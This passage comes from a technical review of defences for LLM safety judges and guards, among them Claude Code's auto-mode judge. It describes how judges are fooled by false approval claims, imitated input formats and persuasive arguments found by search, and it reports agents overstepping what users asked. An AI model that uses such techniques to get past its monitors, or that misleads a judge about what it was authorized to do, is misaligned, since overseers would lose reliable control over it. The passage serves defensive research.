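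The second rubric also reduced the smaller effects. The bypass rate fell from 4.8% to zero for the statement about having weighed the ethics, and from 2.8% to zero for the disclaimer. However, the judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of refusals that ended with a lecture about how dangerous the topic is, compared with 0.4% under the first rubric. That difference is only a handful of replies and could be chance.

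A content-only rubric works because instructions for causing harm remain usable whatever the writer says about them. Phishing is harder to judge by content alone, since a genuine delivery company and a fraudster can send nearly the same request for a fee. The filter has to consider who sent the message and why, and a false approval bears on both. The rubric may therefore help least with phishing, the task where false approvals worked best. The refund reviewers described earlier were told to rely on verified facts, but several of them still accepted made-up ones.

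Li and colleagues suggest two similar changes for Jev but didn't test them. One adds a yes/no question about whether a harmful request is wrapped in a request for a harmless-looking answer. The other names that pattern, and forged verdicts, in the written criteria. The extra question seems more promising because a "yes" could flag the message by itself, while naming the pattern would only add another warning.

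### Warnings and markers around the content

Developers often add a rule against following instructions in the content, or put markers around the content to show where it ends. Kanwat tried both on Shieldstral against text that imitates the guard's input format. That text had previously got all 75 flagged requests through.

The rule made no difference. Changing the brackets in the content so they no longer looked like labels left the bypass rate at 88%, deleting the labels left it at 91%, and surrounding the content with a random code left it at 93%. Kanwat had predicted before the test that this kind of cleaning would solve the problem.

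The rule failed because the imitation doesn't need to give an order. This result doesn't show whether such rules work against commands, because a plain command got none of the 75 requests past Shieldstral even without the rule. The defence Koide and colleagues tested on phishing pages combined a warning with other checks, so the warning's share of the improvement is unknown.

Kanwat also marked the start and end of the content with two reserved tokens, which typed text can't produce and so can't forge. On a broader set of attacks, the bypass rate was 75.0% without the markers and 76.8% with them. The guard had never learned what the markers meant, so it didn't use them.

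The clean separation that Willison asked for in 2022 therefore isn't enough, because the model may ignore it. Even a model that respected the boundary would have to decide how much of the text inside it to believe.

### Training the judge to score the worst part

Kanwat got much better results by retraining Shieldstral. The method keeps an unchanged copy of the original guard, written f₀, and uses its scores as the targets for training. If c is the whole text and S(c) is the set of its segments, the target is:

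$$\text{target}(c) = \max\left(f_0(c),\ \max_{s \in S(c)} f_0(s)\right)$$

Suppose the original guard gives a harmful request with an addition a score of 0.02, so the request would pass. Scored separately, the request gets 0.97 and the addition 0.01. The highest segment score is 0.97, which is also higher than the 0.02 for the whole:

$$\text{target}(c) = \max(0.02,\ \max(0.97,\ 0.01)) = 0.97$$

Training then pushes the new guard's score towards 0.97 when it reads the whole text at once. The formula includes the score for the whole text because some segments are harmful only in combination. If two segments score 0.10 and 0.20 separately but 0.85 together, the target is 0.85.

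Only training requires the segment boundaries, which Kanwat knew from generating the attacks. In use, the guard reads the text in one pass as before. The training set had 16,250 examples, including 1,250 harmless texts with labels and headings, so that the guard wouldn't learn to treat structure as a sign of danger. One training run took about 17 minutes on a single graphics card.

The table compares the original guard with two training runs. The attacks came from families the guard hadn't seen in training and used unfamiliar wording.

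| Measure | Original Shieldstral | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass rate | 75.0% | 0.8% and 1.6% |
| Clean detection rate | 47.1% | 46.4–46.7% |
| False-alarm rate, ordinary harmless items | 5.9% | 5.2–5.3% |
| False-alarm rate, harmless items chosen to look harmful | 51.5% | 52.0–54.3% |

The changes in clean performance are small, although the test can't rule out a drop of several percentage points in detection. Because the original guard sets the targets, the new one also learns to miss the same kinds of harmful items. It still misses more than half of harmful items that contain no added text.

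Training on the correct labels instead of the old guard's scores raised clean detection to 83–85%, and the bypass rate was about 1% in a slightly easier test. However, false alarms rose to 13–15%, and the guard flagged only about 8% of cases in which a harmless item came first and harmful text followed in the imitated format. It had apparently learned to ignore everything after the first item. The guard trained on the worst segment flagged at least 95% of such cases.

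The method also worked on Llama Guard 3, where it cut the bypass rate from 82.0% to 2.5%, but the side effect was worse. The retrained model wrongly flagged 22.5% of harmless content containing a harmless imitation of the format, up from 2.4%. Kanwat doesn't know why. Attackers who could see the retrained Shieldstral's scores and adapt to them still got past it on almost every item.

All these results concern format imitation. Kanwat reports no test of the retrained guard on plain false approvals, which had got up to 19% of flagged items past the original guard. The formula suggests that training on such approvals would work, because an approval is a segment with a low score and adding one cannot lower the target.

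The same property would stop true context from helping. A question about which cleaning products are dangerous to combine may look alarming until the next sentence explains that the writer is labelling a storage cupboard, but under this rule the explanation couldn't lower the score. A request narrowed to a general explanation would also keep the original request's score, as it mostly does on Jev.

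### Pattern detectors

A pattern detector is ordinary software that looks for suspicious strings without a language model. Kanwat built one that flags any text containing a label from a fixed list and sends everything else to the guard. It stopped every attack that used the listed labels. In the test with unfamiliar attacks, 23.2% got through, and almost all of those used labels in languages the list didn't cover.

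The detector also flagged 54.8% of 500 harmless structured texts, such as forms, lists of questions and answers, and chat logs. This was a hard test because Kanwat wrote the texts to resemble the suspicious patterns. On an ordinary sample of 699 harmless items, adding the detector left the false-alarm rate at 5.9%. A developer who screens support tickets or server logs could still find the detector unusable, though one who screens casual chat might hardly notice the false alarms.

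A gentler version uses the same list to split the text into pieces, scores each piece with the guard, and keeps the highest score. It flagged 9.8% of the structured texts, versus 5.8% for the guard alone. It missed 23.4% of the unfamiliar attacks, about as many as the detector did, because it depends on the same list. It also has to run the guard separately on each piece.

Detectors catch commands more easily than statements because commands tend to use the same few phrases. The filter that Maloyan and Namiot tested relied on this. Hu and colleagues checked whether such a filter would catch arguments, which give a bad reason for a wrong answer without ordering anything. Only 17 of their 595 arguments matched a list of command words. The rest reversed 77.6% of Jev's correct decisions. Automated search produced those arguments, so a sentence that someone writes in one attempt would be less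 effective, but the filter would still miss it because it would lack command words.

A list of approval phrases wouldn't solve the problem of false approval claims. Honest business emails often mention reviews, approvals and authorizations too, and a detector can't distinguish the true claims from the false ones.

### Keeping persuasive text away from the judge

A false claim can't sway a judge if it is left out of the judge's input. The best-documented use of this idea is in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which runs commands and edits files on a user's computer. The agent used to ask the user for approval before each risky step. In auto mode, a prompted judge decides instead. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November 2026.

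According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this judge receives the user's messages and the commands that the agent wants to run. The software removes everything the agent has written to explain itself, along with all tool results, including the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic worried that the agent might justify a command persuasively but wrongly, for example by claiming that the user had already implicitly approved a step.

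Suppose a file tells the agent to send the user's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent obeys. The judge sees a command that sends passwords to an outside address, and user messages in which the user never asked for this. It doesn't see the file or the excuse in it.

The judge works in two stages. The first is fast, gives a yes or no, and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about whatever the first flagged.

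| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed nearly all the false alarms but also cleared some dangerous actions that the first stage had flagged. The 17% figure represents only about 9 of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

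Anthropic examined these misses and found that the judge usually recognized the danger but misjudged what the user had permitted. A user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history, but the judge sometimes treated the request as permission to do so. The user's words were real and no one was trying to deceive the judge, yet it still gave too much weight to text that resembled approval. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

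Withholding text also removes useful evidence. If a command cancels a particular job, the judge can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or guessed it. But when Anthropic tested a judge that also read the agent's messages and the tool results, that judge did worse on the actions that users hadn't wanted. A judge that saw only the commands missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

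A judge can also mistake the source of a message when one agent delegates work to another. The first agent's instruction looks like a user message to the second agent's judge, so any task seems authorized. Claude Code therefore checks the task when the first agent delegates it, while it is still clear that the agent chose the task.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later round of testing by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into real programming sessions, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen the judge, whose miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Most of the improvement came from giving the judge more facts, such as whether a code repository is public. The surrounding software can check these facts, unlike the agent's explanations.

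The same article also reports that none of 720 hidden-instruction attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the judge helps, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even without these safeguards.

This defence suits agents because a harmful action is visible in the command itself. An email filter has to read the email, including any false statements in it, but it can still leave out other data that an outsider could have supplied. The false approvals that worked best on Jev were structured entries, and Li and colleagues advise developers not to pass such fields to it as trusted. Withholding text also doesn't help when the attacker is the user, as in the logs that Talos studied, because Claude Code's judge uses the user's messages to determine what the user has permitted.

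### Checking permission outside the model

Software can often look up whether a claim of permission is true. If the compliance department records each mailing it approves, a mail system can check that record and ignore any claim of approval in the email, however convincing it sounds.

Siu and colleagues estimated how much such a check would help agents. Their benchmark has 135 pairs of scenarios. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same request, but they differ in one detail, such as what the user's session allows, that makes the request authorized in only one of them. To pass a pair, an agent must act in the authorized scenario and not in the other.

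| What the agent and software have | Pairs passed, average of ten models |
|---|---|
| No information about permissions or authors | 5.8% |
| Verified labels and a list of permissions in the prompt | 49% |
| The same, plus software that blocks every unauthorized action | 63% |

Blocking makes the unauthorized half correct by definition. The remaining failures are authorized requests that the agents didn't carry out, which blocking can't fix. Siu and colleagues calculated the last row from earlier results instead of running a real checker, so 63% is an upper limit for these agents.

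For two thirds of the pairs, the check is a simple lookup. In the other third, the answer depends on who wrote the document that prompted the action, which a list of permissions doesn't contain. The software would have to track which text led to each action, and that is much harder.

Many safety rules can't be enforced with a lookup. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the plain-language security rules that developers write for Claude Code with the product's built-in permission controls. An automatic classifier matched 16.6% of the rules to a control, and human labels suggest the true share is far lower. A control can block a particular command or folder, but it can't enforce a rule such as "never commit secrets", which requires a judge to read the text and recognize a secret.

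People also write permissions too broadly. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of active command-line users had added their own rule to let certain commands run without asking, and many of these rules allowed practically anything. Auto mode ignores the broadest ones. Its judge is also designed never to approve some actions, such as sending private code or passwords outside the company. A user who wants to do one of these has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A false claim of approval is unlikely to work for these actions, because even real approval wouldn't be enough.

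Checking permissions is the most direct way to counter claims of authority. It also works on claims that an earlier check approved the content, if that check left a record. Only some excuses can be verified. A company knows which fake phishing emails it has sent to its own staff, so it can verify that an email is a training exercise, but it usually can't verify that a stranger is a novelist or a researcher. Even when a claim is confirmed, a judge may still have to assess the content.

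### Sending uncertain verdicts to people

Many filters act on a verdict only if the model is confident and send the rest to a human reviewer. For a question with n options, Jev calculates its confidence from the probability of the likeliest option:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{n \cdot p_{\max} - 1}{n - 1}$$

With two options, such as "phishing" and "legitimate", this is 2p − 1, so a threshold of 0.7 requires a probability of at least 0.85. If Jev assigns an email a 60% probability of being legitimate, the confidence is only 0.2 and the email would go to a person.

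Li and colleagues applied a confidence threshold of 0.7 to the sentence that asks for a general explanation. That sentence had got 7 of 79 flagged requests past Jev, but all seven verdicts fell below the threshold on the question about severity, so a reviewer would have seen each of them. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small. Even if a third of such passes were confident, all seven could have had low confidence by chance. The published result also covers only this sentence on moderation, not the false approvals that worked on phishing.

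Hu and colleagues found much less protection when automated search had produced the text. They looked at questions that Jev had answered correctly and confidently, and used a threshold of 0.8. Before the attack, 99.4% of the answers stayed above it and none of those was wrong. Under attack, 58.7% stayed above it, and 23.5% of those were wrong:

$$0.587 \times 0.235 \approx 0.138$$

About 14% of the attacked requests therefore ended in a wrong decision that no person would have seen. Another 41.3% went to reviewers. Raising the threshold to 0.99 lowered the error rate among automatic decisions to 7.9%, but then only 37.7% of decisions were automatic.

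A sentence written once may be just enough to change a judge's verdict, leaving its confidence in the wrong verdict low, while a search can continue until that confidence is high. That would explain why the two studies disagree, but they also used different tasks and thresholds.

Some detectors are confidently wrong even without any search. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three hidden-instruction detectors, including two sizes of Prompt Guard 2. They missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the type. They gave the missed attacks an average attack probability of no more than about 1%, so escalating uncertain cases would have caught hardly any of them. The attacks were aimed at an assistant, not the detector, so the results show a general weakness in the scores rather than the effect of judge-directed text.

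Standard quality checks can hide this. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. In one of Biswas's tests, Prompt Guard 2 had an error of 0.06 overall, which looks good, but 0.91 on the attacks alone. Only 60 of the 838 texts were attacks, so even missing every one with complete confidence would have added at most 60/838, or 0.07, to the overall error. Attacks are usually rarer than that in real traffic, so they would affect the overall error even less.

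Accurate guards don't necessarily have reliable confidence scores. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best classifiers in its comparison, but their stated probabilities were less trustworthy. *UniGuard* (2026) set a threshold on one kind of input and applied it to others. Without extra training for calibration, its guard would have sent most cases to a reviewer. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guards to give stable verdicts when a text is reworded, and their confidence scores also became more accurate.

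People can catch some of a judge's confident errors by checking confident verdicts as well as uncertain ones. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional* (2026) compared a safety judge with human labels on replies from 12 models. The judge's average confidence on a model's replies was only weakly related to how often it agreed with the human labels (a correlation of 0.31, which could be due to chance). The study recommends that people check at least 10% of replies, drawn from every confidence level.

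Human reviewers also approve dangerous commands. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code in a trial environment and replaced one routine approval request with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's judge blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They refused 6 of the 116 commands that the judge would have allowed.

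Those testers weren't protecting their own work, and the dangerous command arrived unmarked among dozens of harmless ones. A reviewer who sees only doubtful cases has more reason to look closely. That advantage shrinks as the queue grows, and text aimed at the judge can lengthen the queue. When Li and colleagues added a reassuring sentence to harmless requests, the GLM judges held back roughly two or three times as many. Someone who wanted to exhaust the reviewers could add that sentence on purpose.
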